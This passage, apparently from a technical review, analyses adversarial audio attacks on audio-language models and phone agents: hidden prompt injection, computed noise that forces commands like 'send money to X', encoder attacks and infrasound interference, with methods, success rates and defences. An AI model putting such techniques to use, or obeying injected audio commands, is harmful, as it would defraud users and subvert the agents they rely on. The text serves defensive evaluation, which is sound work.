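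Microsoft has a point about the tests, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of testing on complete platforms and devices among their limitations. But in the reply Futurism quotes, Microsoft doesn't name any layer that would have stopped the attack. The most relevant protections for a negotiating agent would be limits on what its tools can do and a confirmation step before an offer becomes binding, and the developer has to add both.

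Chen and colleagues did not test another attack that Futurism describes, in which sound hidden in a YouTube video or podcast hijacks a nearby phone or smart speaker. They sent their recordings to the models as digital files, so the sound never passed through a loudspeaker, a microphone or a telephone line. The article is also wrong to call the sound "inaudible", since people can hear an echo.

AudioHijack's largest limitation, and the first that Chen and colleagues name, is that it needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a different attack, which makes an audio-language model keep generating output. Across three models, that attack succeeded 81% to 87% of the time on the model used to compute it, but only 7% to 13% when transferred to another of the three. A shipper choosing a model for its agent should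 therefore ask whether the provider has published the parameters of a closely related model.

An attacker with a suitable model can compute a recording quickly. For Gemma-3n, this took 32 minutes on two professional graphics cards. Because the same recording works with many requests, the attacker can prepare it days in advance.

### Defences at four levels

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several designed for text or for speech recognisers. They first added a warning to the model's instructions that explained auditory prompt injection, gave an example, and told the model to ignore injected commands. On Voxtral-Mini, the warning cut the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for refusals and phishing links.

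The second defence, self-reflection, has the model compare its finished reply with the user's request and report any sign of an injected command. It caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It almost never detected false refusals or false claims that the audio was empty, since a model can also give such replies legitimately. It would probably miss a false price for the same reason, because an offer of $2,400 is a normal reply to a request to negotiate.

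Two other defences examined the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. One hid part of the audio and measured how much those probabilities changed:

D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after hiding part of the audio, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If hiding some audio changes the probabilities of two possible words from 90% and 10% to 50% each, D is about 0.88. If the probabilities don't change, D is zero. Like WaveGuard, this method relies on computed perturbations being fragile.

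This worked moderately well. The detector ranked a random attacked recording above a random clean one 71% to 85% of the time, depending on how much audio it hid, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it was set so that the miss and false-alarm rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%.

For the other defence, WaveGuard, Chen and colleagues compared word probabilities instead of transcripts, because an audio-language model can answer in many different ways. With each of four distortions, the detector ranked the recordings correctly less than 60% of the time. The distortions may not remove an imitated echo, and the probabilities also fluctuate for other reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that the original WaveGuard would fail on a speech recogniser.

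Chen and colleagues had more success with a detector based on the model's attention, since AudioHijack works by drawing that attention to the recording. For each part of the model, they subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. It caught 93% of the attacks (recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (precision).

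They then tried an adaptive attack that drew less of the model's attention. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, so an attacker can avoid much of the detection with only a modest drop in success. A more determined attacker could include the detector in the search, which the published test does not cover. The detector also needs the model's attention weights, which companies that rent a model usually can't see, so the provider would have to run it.

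### How many alarms would be real

If attacks on phone agents are rare, most of these detectors' alarms will be false. The share that are real is

(T · p) / (T · p + F · (1 − p)),

where T is the true positive rate, F is the false positive rate and p is the share of calls under attack. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is under attack. For self-reflection, T is 0.28 and F is 0.04, so the share is 0.00028 / (0.00028 + 0.03996), or about 0.7%. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Attacks would have to affect one call in eight before half of the alarms were.

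Estimating the attention-based detector's false positive rate requires an extra assumption, because precision depends on the share of attacked recordings in the test. If the researchers used equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, the rate was about 1.9%, rising to 7.7% under the adaptive attack. The table shows what would happen under this assumption in 100,000 calls, 100 of them under attack.

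| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 28 | 3,996 | 0.7% |
| Attention | 93 | About 1,900 | 4.7% |
| Attention, adaptive attack | 69 | About 7,700 | 0.9% |

A precision of 0.98 in the laboratory could therefore mean that 95% of alarms on real calls are false. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the call, a shipper using self-reflection would turn away one honest haulier in 25. If it only makes the agent read the price back, the call takes a few seconds longer. But then the shipper might as well require a read-back on every call, which would also catch the other 72% of attacks, provided that the software reads out the price it is about to record and the hijacked model can't skip the step.

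### Attacks and defences published since

No one appears to have replicated AudioHijack independently. The closest follow-up is *Piggybacking on Perception* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), who object that AudioHijack needs the model's parameters and relies on a single strategy. They simulated a bystander who knows nothing about the model and mixes spoken instructions into the user's speech. They disguised the instructions in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, unusual speed and foreign languages.

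Across 11 models, an average of 49% of these attacks made the model follow the attacker's instruction in a simulated environment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 27%. But Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have followed fewer attacks partly because it understood less of the audio. A negotiating agent that is better at understanding speech could therefore be more accurate with honest callers but also easier to hijack.

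Many of these attacks are audible, unlike the ones Chen and colleagues aimed for. A foreign-language instruction worked 72% of the time on average, but anyone nearby could hear someone speaking. This might not matter on an automated freight call, since nobody at the shipper is listening.

Liu and colleagues also propose a three-stage defence. Software separates the audio into two tracks, checks whether their voices differ, and then transcribes the weaker track to see whether it contains meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if all three checks point to an attack. Averaged over the models, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 71% to 2% for one high-frequency attack and from 72% to 29% for foreign-language instructions. It would probably miss AudioHijack, which contains no second voice to separate.

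Other researchers have tried to make the model itself more resistant. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) covers models that listen and speak at the same time. After extra training, attacks that force a chosen response succeeded 8.3% of the time, down from 91.7%, with a 2.3% loss of quality. This is the largest reduction reported in any of these papers for a forced response, but the attacks hid their perturbations by masking, so the result may not carry over to attacks that imitate an echo. The two rates match 11/12 and 1/12, so there may have been few trials.

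*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) proposes another trained defence, for models that accept several kinds of input. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that need fewer resources and don't change the model's parameters. Some add random noise to the audio to disrupt a perturbation, and others push the model's internal state towards refusal. Pushing the model towards refusal works better against jailbreaks than against attacks that introduce false prices.

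Defences that listen for a second voice can also block harmless requests when people are talking nearby. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on harmless requests with recorded background sound. It wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of requests with sound from a station, street traffic, a bus or a park, but 14% with sound from a cafeteria and 35% with sound from a meeting room where several people were talking. A haulier alone in his cab would rarely trigger it, but a dispatcher calling from a busy office might have to confirm one request in three.

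## Adversarial noise played in the room

AudioHijack needs a recording that the attacker can alter before the model receives it, but a bystander near a live conversation can only add sound to the room. *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bystander could attack a model with computed background noise. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, in a white-box setting. Their noise made the model respond as if it had heard a command when nobody had spoken, and misunderstand people who were speaking.

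### Noise that the model takes for a command

To produce a false command, the researchers searched for a noise x that would

minimise exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)), with x quieter than a set limit.

Here t₁ to tₙ are the pieces of text that make up the command, and p is the probability that the model writes each piece after the ones before it. The whole expression is the command's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is for the model. The perplexity is 2 if every piece has a probability of 50%, and 1 if every piece has a probability of 100%.

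The three commands were "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The noise lasted two or four seconds, and its peak was capped at 1% or 10% of the maximum amplitude. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled ten replies with different random seeds for each of the 12 combinations. All 120 replies matched the command exactly.

The seeds varied only the model's choice of words, so the perfect score shows that a finished noise works reliably, but not that noise for every new command would be as easy to produce. The model also received only the noise, with no speech or written prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the separate wake-phrase detector that voice assistants usually have and the password that a bank would ask for before sending money. Qwen2-Audio wrote the command but had no tools to carry it out.

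An attacker faces fewer of these obstacles with a negotiating agent. The agent is already processing audio during a call, so the attack needs no wake phrase, and prices are a normal part of the conversation. Nobody has tested whether noise can make a model recognize "nineteen hundred", but the phrase is shorter than two of the three commands.

### Attacks on the audio encoder

To interfere with real speech, Sadasivan and colleagues attacked only the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into features for the language model. They searched for a noise δ that would

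maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖²,

where F(x) stands for the features of the speech x. The expression adds up the squared changes in all the features, of which Qwen2-Audio has 960,000. A search could score well by changing a few of them drastically, so the researchers ignored a random half at each step to spread the damage.

They computed the noise using 100 clips of read speech, then added it to 2,000 four-second clips and had the model transcribe them. For comparison, they added random noise of similar size. The last two columns of the table give the share of clips on which the model was unusually uncertain, meaning its transcript had a higher perplexity than 99% of transcripts of clean clips.

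| Limit on the noise | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, computed noise | Unusually uncertain, random noise | Unusually uncertain, computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of maximum amplitude | 21% | 28% | 5.7% | 15.5% |
| 10% of maximum amplitude | 21% | 55% | 17.2% | 62.8% |

These word error rates measure differences from the model's own transcript of the clean clip, not from what the speaker said. In one example, the clean transcript read "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" and the one with random noise read "Lectures." The missing label counts as an error even though the model transcribed the same word. Such differences may explain why random noise produced the same 21% error rate at both levels. The computed noise added 7 points to that rate at the lower level and 34 at the higher one.

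The wrong transcripts could be fluent. For instance, "A man on the well" became "Easier said than done". But the uncertainty offers a possible defence. An agent that asked callers to repeat anything with unusually high perplexity would have caught 63% of the clips with the louder computed noise, while asking only 1% of callers on a clean line to repeat themselves.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used the encoder to force a chosen transcript. Instead of pushing the features away from the real speech, they pulled them towards the features of a spoken command:

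minimise the average over time of 1 − cos(F(x + δ), F(command)).

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each command had a single noise that had to work on any speech. Across 1,000 clips from each of three collections of recordings, Qwen2-Audio output "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time, "I will delete your data" 91.5% and "Hey Qwen" 72.8%. Random noise never produced any of them. One collection contained only single words in one-second clips, and "Unlock the door" still succeeded on 85.5% of those, so an answer as short as a price might be long enough to attack.

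This method needs the encoder's parameters but not the language model's. Many companies build on a public encoder such as Whisper's, so keeping the rest of the model secret may not protect them. However, Ziv and colleagues did not test a second model that shares Qwen2-Audio's encoder, and they added all their noise digitally.

### Misleading a video model through its sound

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual evidence protects a model from adversarial noise, using models that answer questions about videos. They computed a ten-second noise, repeated it under longer soundtracks, and left the pictures and questions unchanged. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

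They tried six objectives on the model VideoLLaMA2, then combined them. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong on a multiple-choice test about everyday scenes.

| Objective of the noise | Answers changed | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Change the audio encoder's features | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
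| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Randomise attention | 17.2% | 0.1 dB |
| Change the language model's internal state | 15.1% | 0.6 dB |
| All six together | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

The combined attack cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, so the pictures gave little protection. The encoder was again the weakest point.

These changes were large. At −6.2 dB, the noise had about four times the power of the soundtrack, whereas the perturbations Carlini and Wagner computed for DeepSpeech were 31 dB quieter than the speech. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues describe some of their attacks as low in perceptual distortion, but they rely partly on a measure designed for comparing images, which they applied to pictures of the sound's frequencies. Among the attacks whose noise was weaker than the soundtrack, the most effective changed 56% of answers, and its noise was almost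 as strong as the soundtrack. Loudness alone does not explain how well an attack worked, though, because the strongest noise in the table changed the fewest answers.

The noise was also specific to the kind of sound used to compute it. The combined attack changed only 13.8% of answers about musical performances. A noise computed with clean speech might similarly fail in the cab of a lorry.

The evidence on whether the noise transfers to other models is weak. Noise computed on VideoLLaMA2 changed 4.6% of answers from Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% from Qwen3-Omni, but it was computed with an objective that changed only 10.3% of answers on VideoLLaMA2 itself. The comparison of encoders is more informative. The encoder attack reduced the similarity between clean and attacked features to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2 but only to 0.75 and 0.70 on the two Qwen models.

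They also added the noise to speech and had Whisper transcribe it. The encoder attack raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 percentage points, while the stronger combined noise raised it by only 49. These results fit poorly with their conclusion that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion.

An agent that asked for a repeat only when it was unsure would probably accept most of the errors caused by the combined attack. When the attack succeeded, VideoLLaMA2's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.85, compared with 0.93 on clean sound. Confidence here is the reciprocal of perplexity, so 0.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.18, close to Qwen2-Audio's average of 1.16 on clean speech.

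### From the file to the loudspeaker

When Sadasivan and colleagues played their original command noise through a loudspeaker, it never worked. Like Yakura and Sakuma, they solved this by averaging the loss over many random changes to the audio during the search. They used three simpler kinds of change instead of simulating room echoes.

They shifted the noise in time by moving a random part of it from the beginning to the end, since an attacker cannot know when the victim's device will start recording. They added random noise so that the result did not depend on details that ordinary background sound would mask. They also removed random bands of frequencies, a technique originally developed for training speech recognisers.

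Removing random frequency bands during the search forces the search to spread the evidence for a command across many bands. This helps because a small loudspeaker plays some frequencies badly. Suppose the model needs 8 units of evidence to recognize a command and the noise supplies 10. Noise with one unit in each of ten bands still works if the loudspeaker loses two of them, but noise with all 10 units in one band fails if the loudspeaker cannot play that band.

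For the test, an HP Chromebook played the noise, an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the researchers gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

| Changes used during the search | Exact matches after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and removed frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten replies, so the last two rows differ by only three replies. The jump from 0% to 70% is much better evidence that removing frequencies was essential. The researchers do not give the distance between the devices. They describe the attack as stealthy, but they used the louder of their two limits and report no test with listeners.

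They also played the computed interfering noise alongside 25 speech clips and sampled four transcripts of each clip. The average perplexity was 14.1 with this noise, 3.0 with random noise and 1.0 with no added noise. In one case, "This cabin was his hermitage" became "His cabin was to perimeters". They give no word error rate for this test, so the results don't show how much playing the noise in the room weakened the attack.

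Telling the model to ignore background noise made little difference. The perplexity under attack was still 12, and the command noise still produced "Hey Qwen" every time. Sadasivan and colleagues tested no other kind of transfer and leave transfer to other models for future work.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a larger effect on a speech recogniser. When the altered speech was played in a room and recorded on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech. But that attack regenerates the whole recording, so a bystander could not use it against someone who is talking.

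### Filters, codecs and an attack that survives them

Sadasivan and colleagues tested three defences against the noise that produced "Hey Qwen", each on both the original file and the iPhone's recording of it. EnCodec is a codec that uses a neural network to compress sound.

| Defence | Attack success, original file | Attack success, recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate raised or lowered by 20% | 100% | 0% |
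| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The attack was easier to disrupt in the recording than in the file, perhaps because playback had already removed some of what it needed. An ordinary telephone line would probably stop this noise too, because it carries 8,000 samples a second, half of Qwen2-Audio's 16,000, and the attack failed at both 0.4 and 0.6 times the original rate.

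None of these attacks was adaptive, and the researchers warn that adaptive ones could get past the defences. For example, shifting the noise in time defeated the attack until the researchers included time shifts in the search.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) shows that a weak test of a codec can be misleading. When the attack was designed without considering the codec, EnCodec cut the word error rate of a small version of Whisper from 38.5% to 10.5%, compared with 5.3% on clean speech.

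They then tried two adaptive attacks. Codecs like EnCodec block the gradient, as discrete tokens do in some audio-language models. The first attack used a common workaround, calculating the gradient as if the codec changed nothing, and the defence still looked strong. The second used a blend of tokens, as Chen and colleagues did, and caused far more errors. The first attack had failed because its gradient was poor, not because the codec removed every harmful perturbation.

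Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, searched for changes to the audio codec EnCodec's internal description of a recording instead of changes to the waveform. A codec keeps the parts of a sound that people notice most, so a perturbation built from those parts is more likely to survive compression. During the search, they also compressed the audio at different rates with Opus, a codec common in internet calls.

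In one test, the attacker phones a bank's voice agent with an ordinary request and tries to force a reply such as a confirmed transfer. After Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second or more, the attack succeeded on Qwen2-Audio 80% to 88% of the time. A waveform attack with the same training succeeded at most 26% of the time. Stronger compression reduced the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni from 76% at 64 kilobits per second to 36% at 16. With AAC, another codec, the attack succeeded on Qwen2-Audio 2% of the time.

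About 88% of the perturbation's energy was below 4,000 Hz, the upper limit of an ordinary phone line, so much of it might survive a call, although the tests covered only the Opus, MP3 and AAC codecs. A person listening to the call would probably notice the perturbation, because the speech had less than four times its power. Roh and colleagues did not play the audio through a loudspeaker. A perturbation computed for one model did not work on the others.

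### On a live call

To change the haulier's price, a bystander would have to play noise that made the speech recogniser output words the bystander had chosen. The noise would have to work while the haulier was talking, when played through a loudspeaker, and after compression by the phone's codec. Each of these has worked in some experiment, but no experiment combined them all.

| Attack | Forces a chosen output | Works over other speech | Works through a loudspeaker | Survives a codec |
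|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, command | Yes | Not tested | Yes | No, with EnCodec |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, interference | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Ziv and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues | No | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Roh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes, with Opus and MP3 |

The phone's own processing is another obstacle. Echo cancellation removes sound that the phone itself has played, so it might weaken a noise that arrives over the call and comes out of the haulier's speakerphone, but it would do little against noise from a bystander's laptop. Noise suppression is more relevant because it is designed to remove background sound. The results with noise reduction suggest that the strength of the suppression would matter a great deal, but none of these experiments used a phone's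 actual call processing.

The haulier's voice is an obstacle mainly for the command noise, which Sadasivan and colleagues tested only without speech. An attacker could wait for a pause, such as when the haulier hesitates after the agent asks for a rate. A turn detector that relies on volume might then accept a burst of noise as his answer. The haulier would probably object when he heard the agent respond to a price he had not named.

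Interference is the easier attack because the attacker doesn't have to make the agent hear a particular price or time the noise exactly. A rival who wanted the same load could play noise near the haulier until the agent gave up or passed the call to a person. The likely loss is a missed deal, unless the agent accepts a wrong figure without checking it.

When an agent runs on a laptop in a meeting room, the audio may never pass through a telephone codec, and the other party can play noise from a loudspeaker at the same table. One drawback compared with inaudible interference is that people in the room could hear the noise.

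## Low-frequency sound that people cannot hear

A rival could try to disrupt a meeting with sound too low for people to hear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on six audio-language models with Intermittent Low-Frequency Lockout, a method that adds a 5 to 20 Hz wave to the speech. The wave carries no words and stays below the speech range, unlike an ultrasonic command, which works because the microphone shifts it into that range. The attack is untargeted, like the interfering noise that Sadasivan and colleagues played.

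### One waveform for every model

The researchers built one waveform and used it unchanged on every recording and every model. They set its timing by running speech through a reference model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and using the model's attention to estimate how long a typical sentence-sized stretch of speech lasts. The wave runs for about that long, pauses, and starts again.

The wave moves through a sequence of frequencies in the 5–20 Hz band, based on how the spectrum of ordinary speech changes over time in a collection of recordings. It passes from one frequency to the next without a jump, because a jump would produce an audible click.

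This method does not require access to the target, because it relies on behavior that speech models seem to share. When the researchers repeated the timing estimate with four models, the results for each collection of recordings differed by at most half a second. They could therefore use the same waveform against GPT and Gemini, whose parameters are secret.

It is less clear why such a slow wave disturbs a model. A 10 Hz wave takes 100 milliseconds to complete a cycle, so a 20-millisecond frame contains only a fifth of it, too little to identify as a tone. The researchers found that during the attack, the share of Qwen3-Omni's attention that went to the audio fell from 7.8% to 5.3% when it was judging emotions and from 4.2% to 3.7% when it was answering general questions. They don't claim that this drop fully explains the errors.

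Further tests on Qwen3-Omni varied the wave's design. The chosen sequence did more damage than a steady tone or a uniform sweep through the frequencies, so the pattern matters as well as the band. Making the wave stronger or leaving it on for more of the time increased the damage only up to a point. Very short segments had no effect.

### Results by task

The tests covered four tasks. MMAU is a multiple-choice test about speech, everyday sounds and music, and RAVDESS tests whether a system can identify the emotion an actor is expressing. The other two tasks are transcribing audiobooks and translating speech. The table gives accuracy on the first two, with random (Gaussian) noise for comparison.

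| Model | General questions, clean | With low-frequency wave | With Gaussian noise | Emotion, clean | With low-frequency wave | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 47% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 29% | 8% | 12% |
| MiniCPM | 71.7% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| StepAudio2 | 70.0% | 56.3% | 60.7% | 75% | 8% | 12% |
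| GPT | 61.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini | 73.7% | 58.3% | 61.7% | 40% | 12% | 17% |

The largest fall was in emotion recognition, where StepAudio2's accuracy dropped by 67 percentage points. The spoken recordings in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) contain seven emotions and a neutral expression, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. All six models scored below that under attack, but GPT was already below it on clean recordings, and MiniCPM was only a little above it.

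The classes are also uneven. Only 96 of the 1,440 speech recordings are neutral, according to *Stacked convolutional neural network for emotion recognition using multi feature speech analysis*. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 6.7%, and one that always gave the same other emotion would score about 13%. With 100 recordings in the test, a score of 8% could come from guessing or from repeating one answer. GPT's 0% is too low for guessing, because a model that guessed would get all 100 wrong only about once in 600,000 runs of the test. Perhaps the model declined to answer or replied in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

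Scores on the general questions fall less, by 11 to 15 points, but models can answer many of these questions without hearing anything. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the source of a "moo sound". With no audio, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% on MMAU and Qwen3-Omni scored 56.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The attack looks more serious when compared with the models' scores without audio. Qwen3-Omni scored 74.7% with clean audio, about 18 points more than with no audio, and the wave removed about 15 of those points. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 12 of the roughly 25 points it gained from audio. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different numbers of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions about speech, by an average of 21.5 points, compared with 9.3 for everyday sounds and 8.5 for music.

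Transcription is the closest of the four tasks to understanding a price. On clean audiobooks, MiniCPM, StepAudio2 and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 3.0% and 3.5%, and the researchers report that the wave made transcription worse. Their strongest claim is that the wave harmed translation more than any other noise did on all six models, but they do not claim this for transcription. An overall word error rate also cannot show whether the wave would garble the haulier's whole sentence, which an agent would probably notice, or only the amount.

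Low confidence would be an unreliable warning, as with the noise that misled VideoLLaMA2. On emotion questions, the probability Qwen3-Omni gave to the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.02, but its confidence in the answer it chose fell only to 0.78. On general questions, its confidence in its chosen answer fell from 0.81 to 0.64. These averages apparently cover only questions the model answered correctly on clean audio, since the two probabilities start out equal.

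### Ordinary noise does nearly as much damage

Gaussian noise of the same overall strength reduced accuracy almost as much as the low-frequency wave. Across the six models and the three categories of general questions, the wave reduced accuracy by 1.2 points more on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. Recordings of natural, mechanical and human noise gave similar results. In emotion recognition, the six models averaged 7.7% with the wave and 10.7% with Gaussian noise.

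On general questions, the low-frequency wave reduced accuracy by 9.8 points more than Carlini and Wagner's perturbations and 11.3 points more than the sound that Raina and colleagues used to silence Whisper. But both earlier attacks were designed to change the transcripts of particular speech recognisers, so neither is a strong baseline for multiple-choice questions put to other models. The case for the low-frequency attack therefore depends on whether people can hear it.

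### How loud an inaudible wave can be

To test whether people could hear the low-frequency wave, 112 students listened to the mixed recordings and rated the noise from 1 (none perceived) to 7 (highly noticeable). The wave averaged 1.33 and clean audio 1.17. The next quietest attack scored 3.75.

These ratings are not convincing, because the students used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which are generally poor at such low frequencies, and may have heard little more than the original speech. *Temporal integration of infrasound at threshold* (Friedrich, Joost and colleagues, 2023) used a system custom-made for this kind of measurement, with an earphone in a sealed housing and a tube leading into the ear. Its 12 listeners could hear tones of 8 and 16 Hz if the tones were loud enough. Longer tones were easier to hear, which is a disadvantage for an attack whose wave runs for seconds at a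 time.

The 20 Hz lower limit of human hearing is a convention, because people can hear lower tones if they are loud enough. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* (Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska, Wszołek and colleagues, 2025) gives average hearing thresholds of 108 dB at 5 Hz, 96 dB at 10 Hz and 88 dB at 16 Hz. Ordinary conversation is around 60 dB, so a 10 Hz tone could have about 60 times the sound pressure of speech before an average young adult noticed it.

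The high hearing threshold for very low tones gives an attacker a wide margin. Once a tone passes that threshold, though, its perceived loudness rises unusually fast with sound level, as Jurado and Marquardt (2026) explain in *Infrasound sensation is mediated by intracochlear electrical potentials*. Below about 12 Hz, people hear separate pulses instead of a continuous tone. Some people are also more sensitive than average. Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues cite data in which 10% of young people could hear a 10 Hz tone at about 90 dB.

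It is hard to tell whether the attack stays within this margin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the root-mean-square value (a form of average strength) of every type of noise to 4, but they don't give a unit when they describe the limit. Neither of the two common scales for digital audio fits all of their results.

Many programs use samples between −1 and 1. On that scale, the wave would be 12 dB above the largest value an ordinary recording can hold and 40 times (32 dB) stronger than speech with a root-mean-square value of 0.1. If people were talking at 60 dB, the wave would reach 92 dB, which an average listener can hear at 16 Hz but not at 10 Hz. Playback equipment would also cut off the peaks and badly distort the speech, yet the students noticed almost nothing.

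The other common scale runs from −32,768 to 32,767. On that scale, a value of 4 would be 78 dB below the maximum, and Gaussian noise that faint is very unlikely to have cut StepAudio2's accuracy from 75% to 12%. While the scale remains unknown, the experiments don't show that people in a room would fail to hear a wave strong enough to disrupt a model.

The researchers also measure stealth physically. No more than 0.08% of the wave's energy lies above 20 Hz, compared with about 99% or more for the other noises. But this is a share of the total, so its importance depends on how strong the wave is. If samples run from −1 to 1, the part above 20 Hz would have a root-mean-square value of about 0.11, roughly as strong as the speech.

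### From a simulated microphone to a real one

Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the wave digitally to recordings to simulate what a microphone would pass on. They never played it through a loudspeaker to attack a model. They cite separate studies of each stage to argue that a real attack is possible.

In one study, a special rotary source produced infrasound that instruments could measure 3.8 km away. In another, a portable device generated it inside an ordinary room. Unmodified Samsung phones have also recorded energy near 10 and 20 Hz from explosions, although their microphones were much less sensitive at those frequencies than a calibrated instrument. Together, these studies show that infrasound can travel through air and enter a phone, but not that enough of this particular wave would reach a model to confuse it.

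A bystander with a laptop probably couldn't carry out the attack, because small loudspeakers move too little air at such low frequencies. Pawlaczyk-Łuszczyńska and colleagues note that barriers do little to stop infrasound, so an attacker with suitable equipment could place the source outside the meeting room. That would be harder with audible noise or ultrasound.

Adding the low-frequency wave to an audio file is easier than playing it through a loudspeaker, and closer to what the researchers tested. For example, a middleman who forwards a haulier's voicemail could add the wave to the recording, though he could only delay or spoil the deal.

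### Asking for a second recording

The researchers' defence, Distributional Requery Guard, looks for an unusual amount of low-frequency energy and, if it finds any, asks for a second recording. It describes each recording by how its strength is spread over the frequencies:

d(f) = Σₜ |X(t, f)| / Σₜ Σ_f |X(t, f)|

Here |X(t, f)| is the strength of frequency f at time t. Dividing by the total removes the effect of overall volume. A standard algorithm sorts the training recordings into a clean group and a disturbed group, and finds the average spectrum of each. The guard assigns a new recording to the group whose average spectrum is nearer to its own.

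Suppose there are only two frequency bands, and the lower one contains 5% of the signal strength in an average clean recording and 70% in an average disturbed one. A new recording with 50% in the lower band is closer to the disturbed average, so the guard requests another recording. This comparison takes very little computation and doesn't require access to the audio-language model.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

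F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The detector trained on a mixture of datasets had F1 scores ranging from 90% on the emotion recordings to 99% on MMAU. On the emotion recordings it caught every attack, but nearly one in five of its alarms was false. If half the test recordings were clean, it wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones. A detector trained only on audiobooks did worse on the emotion recordings, where four in every ten of its alarms were false. A shipper would therefore need to train the detector on calls like its own.

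Detecting the wave does not restore the lost speech. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. The 28.5% matches the average of the scores under attack on speech questions (49.3%) and emotion recognition (7.7%), so it may cover those two tasks. If so, the models averaged 53.6% on clean audio, and the guard recovered about 70% of the loss. The gain was smaller when the wave was still present in the second recording, as it would be if a bystander left the equipment running.

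The guard can also harm performance when there is no attack. In a test that forced it to request a second recording for every clean input, most scores barely changed, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on general questions fell from 75% to 62%, almost as large a drop as under attack. A phone agent would get a second recording by asking the haulier to repeat his price.

### Filters and telephone lines

A simpler defence is to remove the low frequencies before the audio reaches the model. The researchers tried this and two methods for cleaning up noisy speech, and all three recovered less accuracy than the guard did with a clean second recording. The comparison favours the guard, because the other methods had to repair the disturbed audio.

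The filter's poor performance is still surprising. Speech has little energy below about 80 Hz, so removing everything under that frequency should eliminate a 5–20 Hz wave and leave the words intact. The small share of the wave's energy above 20 Hz may explain the result. If the wave was far stronger than the speech, a filter that removed only frequencies below 20 Hz would leave enough of it to interfere. A higher cut-off would remove more of the wave and is worth testing before a developer adopts anything more complicated.

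A traditional telephone channel already has a higher cut-off, as it carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Its lower limit is 15 times the wave's highest frequency. Phones may also filter out low frequencies before the audio reaches the line, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such filters can weaken the signal. They didn't test the attack on a call, but the wave is unlikely to reach a phone agent in a harmful form.

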